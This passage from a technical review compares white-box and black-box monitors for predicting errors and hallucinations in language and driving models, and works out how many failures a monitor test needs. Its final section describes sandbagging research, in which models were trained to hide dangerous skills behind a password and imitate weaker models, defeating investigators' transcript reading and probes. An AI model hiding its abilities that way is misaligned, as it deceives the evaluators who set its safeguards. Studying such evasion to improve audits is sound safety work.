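He and colleagues applied the same approach to code from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with one graph for each line. This is an extension by an overlapping team, since Zhao helped lead both studies. They added a ratio that compares the influence of the error nodes with that of the features:

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_{u \in \text{errors}} \sum_v |w_{uv}|}{\sum_{u \in \text{features}} \sum_v |w_{uv}|}$$

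If error nodes contribute 30 units of influence and features contribute 60, $\eta$ is 0.5. A high value is treated as a warning because it means that much of the computation lies outside what the transcoders can represent.

The AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++. The best baselines reached 0.51, 0.58 and 0.59, but He and colleagues compared only scores that need no training, and included neither a trained probe nor a text reader. GPT-4o produced the labels by reading each line, so if the labels are accurate, a text reader can do this task well. Running the code on test cases also requires no internal access, but someone has to write the tests, and the tests may miss unusual inputs.

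In tests by He and colleagues, a classifier trained on one programming language did little better than guessing on another (AUROC 0.53 to 0.62), even though the problems were the same in all three languages. They nevertheless describe the signs of error as robust across languages.

They also repaired a bug in a binary search, which halves the range of possible positions at each step. The model wrote `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, so the range could stop shrinking and the program would run forever. Suppressing one feature made the model write the correct line. As with the arithmetic cases, they report no success rate.

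In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can still answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, built graphs for Llama 3 8B in which the nodes are tokens. The graphs for correct answers tended to have longer paths and denser connections, with influence spread over more tokens. A neural network trained on 500 graphs from each of three question sets predicted whether new answers were right. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it was 11.5 percentage points more accurate than asking Llama whether its own answer was correct.

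Self-assessment is an easy baseline to beat. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) tested the same kind of self-assessment on 11 models and found an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.57, the worst of six baselines. Guo and colleagues used no other baseline, so their result does not show that the graph is better than a simpler signal such as answer probability.

Guo and colleagues also tried to prevent errors. Their graphs suggested that wrong answers come from the model using the documents before it has properly processed the question. They therefore increased attention between the question's tokens in the early layers, reduced early attention to the documents, and strengthened the question's influence on the answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions with both useful and distracting documents. They seem to have used the same questions to find the pattern, so the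 gain on new questions could be smaller.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compare their method with text readers trained on the same data. They split the documents and the answer into fragments and use attributions to find which fragments each part of the answer depends on most. A small language model then reads each part of the answer together with its main sources and judges whether that part is supported. In the examples they studied, unsupported statements depended more on the answering model's own earlier sentences and less on the documents.

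Hu and colleagues report F1, which weights precision and recall equally. On answers from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, their method scored 76.6%. Two larger language models that they trained to read the answers scored 63.6% and 61.9%, and a probe scored 66.3%. They suggest that the two larger models had too little training data. About 52% of the 989 answers contain a hallucination, so a monitor that flagged every answer would have a precision of 52%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 68%. The two larger models scored lower than that, so they are a poor test of how well hallucinations can be detected from text alone.

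A better control would use the same small language model in both conditions. Before this study, that model had learned from a great deal of data to judge whether one text agrees with another. Giving it the document fragments with the most similar wording, instead of those with the highest attributions, would show how much the attributions add.

### Errors that a model repeats consistently

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) uses gradients with respect to the model's weights to look for the consistently repeated errors that sampling methods miss. The method is therefore white-box, but it does not attribute the answer to parts of the input.

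Their idea is that a model learns a well-supported fact from many different contexts, so small disturbances should not matter much. A false belief that the model memorised from a few examples should be more fragile. To test an answer such as "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan", the method picks out the name and computes the gradient of the loss for that name, $g$, using the weights of the last layer. It then adds random noise to the vectors that represent the question and computes a second gradient, $g'$. The score is

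$$S = \lVert g \rVert\,\big(1 - \cos(g, g')\big)$$

where $\cos(g, g')$ is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction. A gradient of length 2 that barely turns, with a cosine of 0.9, gives a score of 0.2. A gradient of length 5 with a cosine of 0.4 gives 3.0.

For their main test, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which the answers largely agreed. On two Llama models and three sets of questions, their method's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78. It beat the best baseline by about 12 points on both models for one set of questions, but by only 0.5 to 3 points for the other two. A version of semantic entropy reached 0.76 in one of the tests, which would have been impossible if every question in the subset had received the same answer each time. The subset must therefore include some errors that the model does not repeat reliably.

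The theory behind the score is also incomplete. Liew and colleagues prove that noise changes the gradient more where the loss curves sharply, but the proof assumes that the original gradient is zero. In that case, $\lVert g \rVert$ and the score are both zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. In practice the gradient is not zero, and its length partly reflects confidence. For a single token with probability $p$, the loss changes with that token's logit at the rate $p - 1$, whose magnitude is 40 times larger at $p = 0.6$ than at $p = 0.99$. Their main comparisons omit the obvious baseline, the probability of the name alone.

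A separate check gave the theory some direct support. The score had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured sharpness of the loss, and this sharpness was on average 2.5 times higher for repeated errors than for facts. But true facts that appear rarely in the training data may be just as fragile, and Liew and colleagues expect the method to flag some of them as errors.

Kamat and colleagues use gradients to detect errors without looking at the model's answer. They compute the gradient for a fixed reply such as "Sure" and compare it, layer by layer, with the average gradient for questions that the model is known to answer correctly or incorrectly. On trivia questions, their method's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86 across the 11 models, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy and 0.69 to 0.77 for a probe on the last layer's activations. The gradient method roughly doubles the computation for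 each question, while semantic entropy with ten samples multiplies it by ten.

This score does not depend on the answer, so it estimates whether the model is likely to get this kind of question wrong rather than detecting a hallucination in the text. It could therefore flag an error that the model repeats consistently. Since some topics are harder for every model, the natural black-box comparison is a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the question. Kamat and colleagues did not include one, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the model's internals.

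### Explaining failures that are already known

An engineer who is diagnosing a known failure usually also knows what the output should have been. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use that knowledge to ask why a model chose a wrong token over a right one. They attribute the difference between the two logits,

$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}}$$

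to the tokens in the prompt and to the model's internal states. Their attribution method, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from this difference and divides it among the nodes of each earlier layer in turn. A monitor could not do the same during use, because it would not know the right token.

In one example, a user asks for a travel plan without commas, but a model with 0.6 billion parameters uses a comma anyway. The heatmap shows that the word "commas" in the instruction barely discouraged the comma. In a related model with 4 billion parameters, the same word clearly discouraged it.

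Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures on four benchmarks, but only about 196 of them, or 21%, were suitable for analysis. Each needed an identifiable first wrong token and a replacement that led the model toward a correct answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the right token's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. Four language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed.

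| Benchmark | Failures | Suitable for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% |
| Agent tasks (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% |
| Writing code (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% |

On three of the benchmarks, a heatmap of the prompt was enough to explain most of the suitable cases, usually by showing that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. Even if every suitable case had a convincing explanation, the method would have explained only about a fifth of all failures. Attribution could still explain some of the rest, since a small model may be unable to recover even after someone corrects its first wrong token.

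The quality of the explanations is also hard to judge. Two of the researchers assessed them by inspecting the heatmaps and graphs, but they already knew the right answer, which may have made it easy to see why a word deserved more weight. A test that masked words in the prompt provides stronger evidence. Masking about two of the words with the highest attributions was typically enough to change the model's choice. An engineer could use this to find the part of a prompt that needs rewriting.

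Tan and colleagues also tested larger models on the instruction-following failures, and these models corrected most of them. In the corrected cases, the attributions favoured the right token more strongly. This is largely expected, because the attributions roughly add up to the difference between the two tokens' logits. The more informative result is that the instruction itself clearly counted against the wrong token in the larger models, although it had not done so in the smallest one.

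Mathematics was the main exception, as many of those failures remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues built attribution graphs. In one, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41, and wrote 0 instead of 1 as the second decimal digit. No word in the prompt accounts for that digit. The graphs treat each token's vector in each layer as a single node, and Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining such errors would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

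## Does internal access add anything once inputs and outputs are known?

A model's internals contain no information about its errors that the full input and output lack, but they can make that information easier for a monitor to extract. Testing whether they help in practice requires adding them to a monitor that already works well without them. An audit of two driving models did this and found no clear gain. Studies of language models have found some signs of a gain, but most lack a strong text-only monitor for comparison.

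### Why internals hold no new information

Once training ends, a steering network is a fixed function, so the same camera image always produces the same activations and the same steering angle. Let $x$ be the full input, $h(x)$ the activations, and $y$ a label that equals 1 when the output is wrong. Since $x$ determines $h(x)$,

$$P(y=1 \mid x, h(x)) = P(y=1 \mid x)$$

The input and the fixed weights determine a model's activations, gradients, saliency maps and attribution graphs. An ideal monitor that has the input would therefore give each case the same score with or without them.

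The full input means everything that affects the output. If a driving model keeps features from earlier frames, those frames are part of the input. The equation does not apply to a monitor that has only the outputs, because two different road scenes can produce the same steering angle, and the activations may show which scene the car is facing.

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. A model might answer "Canberra" in seven samples out of ten and "Sydney" in two. A monitor that reads only the question cannot tell which answer the model gave, but one that also reads the answer can do so as well as a probe on the activations during the answer. The question and the answer's tokens together determine those activations, so a fair comparison gives the text monitor both. But if a provider hides the system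 prompt or the model's reasoning from an outside evaluator, the activations can carry information that the visible text lacks.

Real monitors are not ideal, however. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the standard mathematical sense they contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but they are useless to someone who cannot decrypt them. The paper therefore measures information relative to a set $V$ of predictors that someone could actually use. With $H_V(y \mid x)$ as the lowest average log loss that any predictor in $V$ can reach from $x$, and $H_V(y)$ as the lowest it can reach with no input, the usable information is

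$$I_V(x \to y) = H_V(y) - H_V(y \mid x)$$

By this measure, computation can increase the available information, for example by decrypting the messages. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that computing a feature from the input creates no new information and only makes the existing information more usable.

For example, suppose an X-ray classifier fails exactly when the side of the body written on the order form differs from the side in the image. Each is left or right half the time, independently of the other. A linear monitor given both sides can do no better than guess, because neither side alone is correlated with the error, so the usable information is zero. If one of the classifier's neurons is active whenever the sides differ, the same monitor can use that neuron to predict every failure, and the usable information is one bit. A monitor with a small hidden layer could learn the comparison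 without the neuron.

In practice, internal access can help when a monitor has few failures to learn from. A driving model may have learned from millions of images, while its monitor has only a few hundred failures. With access to the model's activations, the monitor does not have to learn to recognise roads and cars from scratch.

### How to measure what internals add

*Conditional probing* (2021) gives a direct test. If $b$ is the information that a monitor already has, the value of adding the activations $h$ is

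$$H_V(y \mid b) - H_V(y \mid b, h)$$

Researchers train one monitor on $b$ and another on both $b$ and the activations $h$, then test them on the same cases. The first monitor gets zeros in place of the activations so that both monitors have the same design.

Whether a probe of a model's internals adds anything to a monitor of its outputs depends on which errors each one catches, and their separate scores don't show this. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which the output monitor catches 60 and the probe catches 50. If the output monitor misses 30 of the probe's 50, the two together catch 90. If it catches all 50, the probe adds nothing.

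*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) also divides the gain by the room for improvement. It uses $R^2$, the share of the variation in a quantity that a predictor explains. Suppose a baseline explains 50% of the variation in the size of steering errors, adding the activations raises this to 60%, and the limit for any predictor using the full input is 90%. The activations then supply 10 of the 40 available percentage points, or a quarter. The limit is below 100% when errors depend partly on things the input does not contain, such as where the driver wants to go. For most real models nobody knows the limit, so researchers usually report only the gain.

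### An audit of two driving models

In September 2026, Advani and colleagues tested whether internal access helps predict the failures of two driving models. LaneSegNet uses seven cameras to map the lanes around the car. VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds as six points. They trained small neural networks to predict each model's failures from its internals, from information available outside the model, or from both.

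For LaneSegNet, the outside information was 167 numbers describing the predicted lanes, such as their length, curvature and confidence. For VAD, it was 24 numbers describing the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command (such as a left turn). The monitors without internals did not receive the camera images, so the internals could have contained information that these monitors lacked.

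The table shows the AUROC for several definitions of failure. The planning errors in rows two to four are differences from a human driver's path.

| Failure | Internals only | Without internals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane mapping: matched lanes off by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Planning: path off by more than 2 m on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planning: more than 1 m to one side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
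| Planning: final direction off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Planning: path touches the road boundary when the human's does not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Internals predicted failures well, but adding them to inputs and outputs gave no clear improvement in any comparison. For lane mapping, adding them changed the AUROC by −0.0135 (95% confidence interval −0.0347 to 0.0080). Across five training runs, the average change was +0.0061 (interval −0.0158 to 0.0273). A gain of more than about 0.03 is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. For planning, Advani and colleagues report no statistically clear gain and show the intervals only as error bars in a chart.

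The combined monitors often did slightly worse than those without the internals. More information would never hurt an ideal monitor, but these probably had too few examples to learn to use hundreds of extra numbers. Advani and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler combination for lane mapping, which kept the two monitors separate and learned how much weight to give each score. This raised the AUROC by 0.0069, with an interval from −0.0021 to 0.0151. If an operator withheld the riskiest 20% of the maps, the failure rate among the rest would be 32.78% with this combination and 32.86% without the internals.

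Whether internal access appears to add anything depends on the baseline. When Advani and colleagues also counted planned collisions as failures, the internals predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.844. The car's motion and the driving command reached 0.753, and the planned path and the command reached 0.815, so internal access would have looked valuable against either baseline. But the motion, command, and planned path together reached 0.900, and adding the internals lowered this to 0.890.

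The planning monitor also had an advantage in some of these tests because it received the planned path, which partly determines the distance from the human driver's path. The boundary test is a better check because it depends on a map that the monitor did not have, and the internals did not help there either. When failure was instead defined as a planned path passing within 1 m of another road user, the internals alone reached 0.705 and the outside information alone reached 0.703.

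The high scores for the direction of travel are misleading. Errors of more than 10° are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can score well by recognising turns. The driving command alone predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.795. On strongly curved paths, where most of these errors occur, every monitor performed close to chance, so an operator could not rely on one to predict which turns the car would get wrong.

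The audit covers two models and fairly simple monitors, so a more elaborate monitor might find useful information in the models' internals. Advani and colleagues tested activations rather than attributions. They used recorded drives in which the car never followed VAD's plan, so a planned path that touches the boundary is only a proxy for an accident. For lane mapping, their definition of failure ignores lanes that the model missed or invented.

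They also did not test a change of conditions, or whether a monitor trained on one model's internals would work on another model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, point out that such monitors for robots are accurate in familiar settings but need retraining for each new model. Their own monitor reduces the internals to three measures, including how varied the robot's recent actions are. It transferred to new models and settings without labelled failures from them, and reached 70% accuracy on real-world tasks.

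### Sixteen hallucination detectors

In the broadest comparison of access levels for language models, Li and colleagues ran 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets, using the same generated answers for every detector. With Llama 3.2 3B, the average AUROC was 0.661 for black-box detectors, 0.665 for gray-box and 0.659 for white-box. With Qwen3 8B, the averages were 0.606, 0.646 and 0.650. More access therefore improved average performance only a little, and sometimes not at all.

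These averages include some weak methods, though. Two white-box detectors scored 0.75 and 0.57 on the same Llama model. An operator would choose a good detector, so the best result at each level is more relevant. The next table gives the best AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
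| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Science | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Use of software tools | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

White-box detectors have the best score on seven of the eight tasks. Some of this lead is due to selection, because there are eight white-box methods but only five gray-box and three black-box ones. A more serious problem is that two probes trained on labelled answers, SAPLMA and PRISM, account for five of the eight best white-box scores, while none of the black-box or gray-box detectors were trained on those labels. The comparison therefore cannot separate the value of internal access from the value of training on those labels. Testing a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the question and answer would help to separate them.

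Some datasets also let a probe succeed for the wrong reason. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these four, a simple measure of how similar the wording is to the reference answer had an AUROC of 0.98. Operators could not use this measure because it requires the reference answer, but its high AUROC shows that a probe could score well by picking up wording.

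In the other two datasets the model writes its answer freely, and the wording measure did no better than guessing. Two trained probes reached about 0.91 on one of them, so this flaw does not explain their success there. On the other, RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Li and colleagues' 0.80 for retrieved documents also comes from RAGTruth, but they generated new answers and labelled them with GPT-4o-mini, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used human experts' labels. A detector's score can apparently depend as much on the answers and labels as on its access to the model.

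### Does a model have private information about its own errors?

If a model's activations contain special information about its errors, they should predict those errors better than another model's activations do. This comparison is a useful substitute for the incremental test because the other model receives only the text.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (*Generalized Correctness Models*, 2026) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each of them would answer exam questions correctly. Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness. This particular result is weak evidence because Llama's average score on the exam is 78.3%, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as either model.

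When the predictors were also given the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen being able to answer more of the questions correctly. A stronger model's judgement of an answer can therefore be more useful than that of the model that produced it.

They also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3 8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models. It received the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote the answer. Its AUROC was 0.890 for answers by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.865 for answers by Gemma 3 27B. When trained only on the history of the model it was judging, it reached 0.857 and 0.811. The hallucination benchmarks lack this kind of black-box baseline. However, it needs thousands of labelled answers, and the main comparison does not include a probe on the judged model.

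Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, gave questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes on the activations recorded before any model answered. Each probe predicted whether one target model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, probes on the target's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's.

The reason may be that models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe that predicts Gemma's failures also predicts Llama's fairly well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the test on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the target model's own activations now had a consistent advantage. With a larger fourth model added to the outside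 models, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. On mathematical questions, there was still no advantage.

Their explanation is that factual errors depend on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on its structure, which any model can represent. This also fits the theory, because the question contains all the information in both cases, but to predict factual errors an outside monitor would need to learn which facts the target has failed to memorise.

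The gain on these selected questions overstates the practical benefit. On each one, exactly one of Llama and Gemma is right, so a probe that detects Gemma's success gives the wrong prediction for Llama. The selection excludes questions that both models get right or both get wrong, where that probe would have been useful. An operator also cannot select these questions in advance, because doing so requires knowing which model is right. On ordinary questions, where the models sometimes both succeed or both fail, the benefit mostly disappeared.

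Ashuach and colleagues also reduced the questions to their names and nouns. These words alone accounted for a substantial part of the probes' performance on factual questions. A simple classifier that reads the question might therefore match much of the probes' performance.

An operator without internal access to the target model can still use another model's activations. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, ran text written by one small language model through another, and used the second model's activations to find where hallucinations begin. They report that this can match or beat using the first model's own activations, even when the second model is smaller. Such a monitor is black-box by the definitions used here, because it needs only the monitored model's text.

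### Predicting whether a second attempt will succeed

The best evidence that internal access adds something comes from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, which answered each one, stated its confidence, judged whether its answer was right, and then answered again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The researchers trained probes on the activations at the line break just after the first answer.

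For wrong answers, the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.958 in predicting whether the model would judge its answer to be wrong. The best combination of other signals, such as stated confidence and output probabilities, reached 0.715. This large difference has limited practical value because the probe predicts the model's next reply, which an operator could get by asking the model to judge its answer.

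Predicting whether the second attempt will be right is harder. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were correct. Stated confidence and output probabilities together could not predict which ones (AUROC 0.475), while the probe reached 0.614. Adding the probe's score to this gray-box baseline gave a statistically significant improvement.

An AUROC of 0.614 is too low to help much in deciding which questions to send to a person. But the effect was larger with Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probe reached 0.774, compared with 0.568 for the other signals. It was also larger on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where Gemma's probe reached 0.862 and the other signals did no better than guessing.

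The baseline is still narrow because it uses only a few numbers and not the text. A classifier given the question and the first answer might learn which kinds of mistake are easy to correct. Kumaran and colleagues partly address this by controlling for an estimate of whether the model can recall the answer at all, and the activations still helped. But that estimate also comes from a probe, so it does not show what a classifier could have predicted from the text.

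### Trying to reproduce white-box monitors

Internal access is useful to an operator only if the monitor also works outside the laboratory that built it. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to rerun two published white-box monitors and adapted a third tool to the same task:

- SelfChecker estimates the most likely class from the features in each layer of a network. It raises an alarm when most of the selected layers disagree with the final output.
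- DeepInfer works backward from the output to find conditions that the inputs should satisfy, then checks new inputs against them.
- Prophecy, the adapted tool, fits decision trees to neuron values to separate correct outputs from errors.

Pinconschi and colleagues reproduced SelfChecker's results on the one image classifier that came with its code, where it caught 64% of the errors and flagged 3% of the correct outputs. They matched DeepInfer's results for eight small models of diabetes and house prices but not for 21 models of bank customers and credit risk. They found different versions of the same script for different models, and results that depended on values saved in a file. They could not reliably reproduce a second set of DeepInfer's results, even after contacting its developers.

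DeepInfer stopped with an error on images, and SelfChecker did the same on tabular data. Prophecy ran on both types of data without changes, but Pinconschi and colleagues had to change the other two programs before they could compare all three.

DeepInfer ranks first on average, but the counts behind the ranking are inconsistent. The first bank model reportedly made 202 errors on 1,058 test cases, so each monitor's caught and missed errors should add up to 202. They add up to 648 for DeepInfer, 538 for SelfChecker and 232 for Prophecy. On the image classifier, which made 1,955 errors, DeepInfer's caught and missed errors add up to 4,401. The three tools evidently did not use the same definition of an error, so the ranking is unreliable. The counts from the reproduction of SelfChecker on the image classifier do add up to 1,955.

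The study by Pinconschi and colleagues has no baseline that works without internal access. They left out softmax confidence because earlier researchers had called it unreliable, although it was the hardest score to beat in the 2022 benchmarks. SelfChecker's 64% recall is reproducible, but the study does not show that an operator needs access to the network's layers to achieve it.

### Attribution methods that have not faced the test

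Two attribution studies come close to testing whether internal access adds anything beyond inputs and outputs, and their results differ. LIME and SHAP attributions improved Ye and Durrett's error predictor for question answering, but neither method requires internal access. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, adding saliency maps to confidence made error detection worse at a new hospital.

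For most other attribution-based monitors, the main experiments compare separate monitors or use a weak baseline:

| Method | Main comparison so far | Incremental test still needed |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye (saliency maps for driving) | SelfOracle and ensembles, each on its own | An ensemble with and without the saliency score |
| Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (attribution graphs) | Output scores and probes, each on its own | A trained text reader with and without the graph |
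| Attribution-based confidence | A calibration model | Softmax confidence with and without the attribution score |
| Heatmap overlap for factory defects | Confidence at a single threshold | Confidence with and without the overlap score |
| Attribution graphs for retrieved documents | The model's judgement of its own answer | A trained text reader with and without the graph |

Researchers could fairly easily test whether attribution graphs add anything to the text when predicting errors, using the arithmetic steps that Zhao and colleagues have already labelled. They could train a model to predict those labels from the text alone, then add the graph measurements and see whether it catches more errors on new problems.

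A test for ThirdEye would need more driving data. The 2024 re-test had 265 failures, but many came from the same laps and so were not independent. Even with 4,439 test frames, the lane-mapping audit had a confidence interval that extended about 0.02 on either side of the estimate. With the existing simulations, researchers could probably detect a large gain from saliency maps but not a small one.

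## Which safety claims depend on which approach?

Determining whether a monitor catches enough failures requires testing it on a sample of failures, and access to the model's internals does not reduce the number needed. Such access matters more for claims about why a model fails or whether it is hiding an ability, but even then the strongest evidence usually comes from changing the input or the model and running the model again.

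| Claim | Is black-box evidence enough? | Do internals help? | What neither can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches a stated share of failures | Yes, with enough independent, correctly labelled failures | They may improve the monitor, but the test stays the same | That the share holds for kinds of failure absent from the test |
| The system stays within familiar conditions | Mostly, because sensors and input checks can measure the conditions | Sometimes, for subtle differences | That the model is right in familiar conditions |
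| The model relies on the right features | Partly, by changing a feature and watching the output | Yes, to suggest features that nobody thought to change | That it relies on the same features for every input |
| Engineers have found and fixed the cause of a failure | For the fix, yes; for the cause, only partly | Yes, to locate a part of the model to change | That no other cause can produce the same failure |
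| A poor test result shows inability and not unwillingness | No, because a capable model can imitate a weak one | Yes, but retraining the model helps more than reading its activations | That no other method would bring out more ability |

### How many failures a test needs

Suppose a monitor misses a share $m$ of all failures. If the failures in a test are independent, the chance that it catches all $n$ of them is $(1-m)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $m$ is below 1%, the test must be long enough that a monitor with $m = 0.01$ would get a perfect score at most 5% of the time:

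$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

That takes 299 failures with no misses. Allowing one miss raises the number to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The tester has to decide in advance how many misses to allow, because extending the test after each miss gives a bad monitor extra chances to pass.

If a monitor catches all $n$ failures in a test, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its recall is above $0.05^{1/n}$. The factory monitor by Dong and colleagues caught all 14 missed defects in one dataset, which supports a recall above 81%. Their smaller dataset had only one missed defect, which the monitor also caught, but that supports only a recall above 5%. The robot monitor by Ahmed and colleagues caught 76 of 77 simulated failures, so its recall is probably above 94%.

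The rarer failures are, the more outputs the test needs. If 5% of outputs are wrong, collecting 299 failures takes about 6,000 outputs, and if 0.2% are wrong, it takes about 150,000. Someone also has to establish the right answer for each output. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that disengaged (handed control back to a person) 110 times in 1.4 million miles on the road. At that rate, 299 disengagements would take about 3.8 million miles.

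The calculation does not depend on how the monitor works, so a probe and a camera-based autoencoder each need 299 failures. Knowledge of the design can shorten the test only if the tester counts it as evidence beforehand. In the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, evidence from development sets a prior belief, which trials then update. If the prior belief were worth 100 caught failures, about 200 more would be enough. But the tester would have to justify that figure, and none of the attribution studies described so far provides one.

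An alarm that always fires would also pass this test, so a useful claim states the false alarm rate at the same threshold. The tester has to set that threshold before seeing the results, so the best-of-many figures from Grewal and colleagues don't qualify.

### Why failures from a few simulated models are not independent

In a simulator, one faulty network can leave the road dozens of times for the same reason. Suppose a monitor cannot detect one kind of fault in ten but catches every failure from the other kinds. If all kinds cause equally many failures, it misses 10% of them. A tester gives each of six networks one randomly chosen kind of fault and records 50 failures from each. The monitor has a 53% chance ($0.9^6$) of catching all 300, because it does so whenever none of the six networks has the kind it cannot detect. If each of the 300 failures came from a separately chosen fault, the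 chance of catching them all would be practically zero.

Roughly 230 of the 349 failures in the ThirdEye test came from 20 laps by damaged versions of one steering network on one track, so they may not be independent. If they were, catching all 230 would support a recall above 98%. If all the failures within a lap share a cause, there are at most 20 independent results, and catching them all would only support a recall above 86%. Some of the laps may also share a fault, which would weaken the evidence further.

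Running the same networks for more laps would not help much. The tester needs more networks, with different faults that resemble those in real use. Training a network with a bad learning rate is an easy way to create a fault, but a company would probably notice that fault before selling the car.

### Familiar conditions, features and repairs

An operator can often check the conditions without using the model. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a light sensor that detects when a drone is flying in bad light. Detecting subtler changes may require comparing several inputs or using a method such as *GAIA*, which looks for unusual gradients. But Guérin and colleagues showed that a model can also be wrong in familiar conditions.

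Changing a feature and rerunning the model directly tests whether the model relies on that feature, as with the date printed on the X-rays. This test covers only the features that someone thought to change. A model's internals can suggest other features to test, but they seldom show whether the model relies on them, because methods such as SHAP are subject to the impossibility theorem and many saliency maps highlight features that the model ignores.

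Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that access to a model's internals can provide stronger evidence that the model does not use a feature. Their example is a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can search for such answers and find none, but internal access also lets the auditor check whether a classifier can tell from the activations if the user said they were conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model has no information about the user's politics to adapt to.

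The argument is valid, but its condition will rarely hold, because a model that can repeat what the user said must carry that information somewhere in its activations. A classifier may also be too weak to extract information that is present, as with the encrypted messages in the theory of usable information.

Repairing a fault involves both kinds of evidence. An engineer can use a model's internals to find where to intervene, as Zhao and colleagues did when they suppressed a multiplication feature. Checking whether the repair works in general requires black-box testing. If a fault used to affect one in 20 problems of some kind, showing that it now affects fewer than one in 100 takes 299 new problems without an error. The engineer also has to rerun ordinary cases to check that the repair didn't break them.

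Casper and colleagues point out that black-box methods mainly allow developers to repair a model by training it on examples where it failed, which may leave the underlying fault in place. Some language models lost almost all the effects of their safety training after further training on a few harmful examples. Testing the repaired model's outputs would miss this weakness, because it appears only when someone trains the model again.

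### Inability or unwillingness

A language model may do badly on a test of dangerous skills because it lacks them or because it is hiding them, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that hides a skill could be released with too few. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could tell the difference.

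One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, doing badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the team prove that these models had the ability. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models without training them. It classified only one of the five correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one sandbagging model.

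Reading transcripts and trying different prompts failed because the first team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model. If the imitation is good enough, a sandbagging model gives the same answers as the weaker one, and more queries do not help unless one happens to contain the password. Probes for deception did better, correctly indicating sandbagging in one model across many tests, but the odd habits of the harmless models also triggered them.

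Training the models was the most effective method. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training sometimes improved harmless models as well, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train, the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly.

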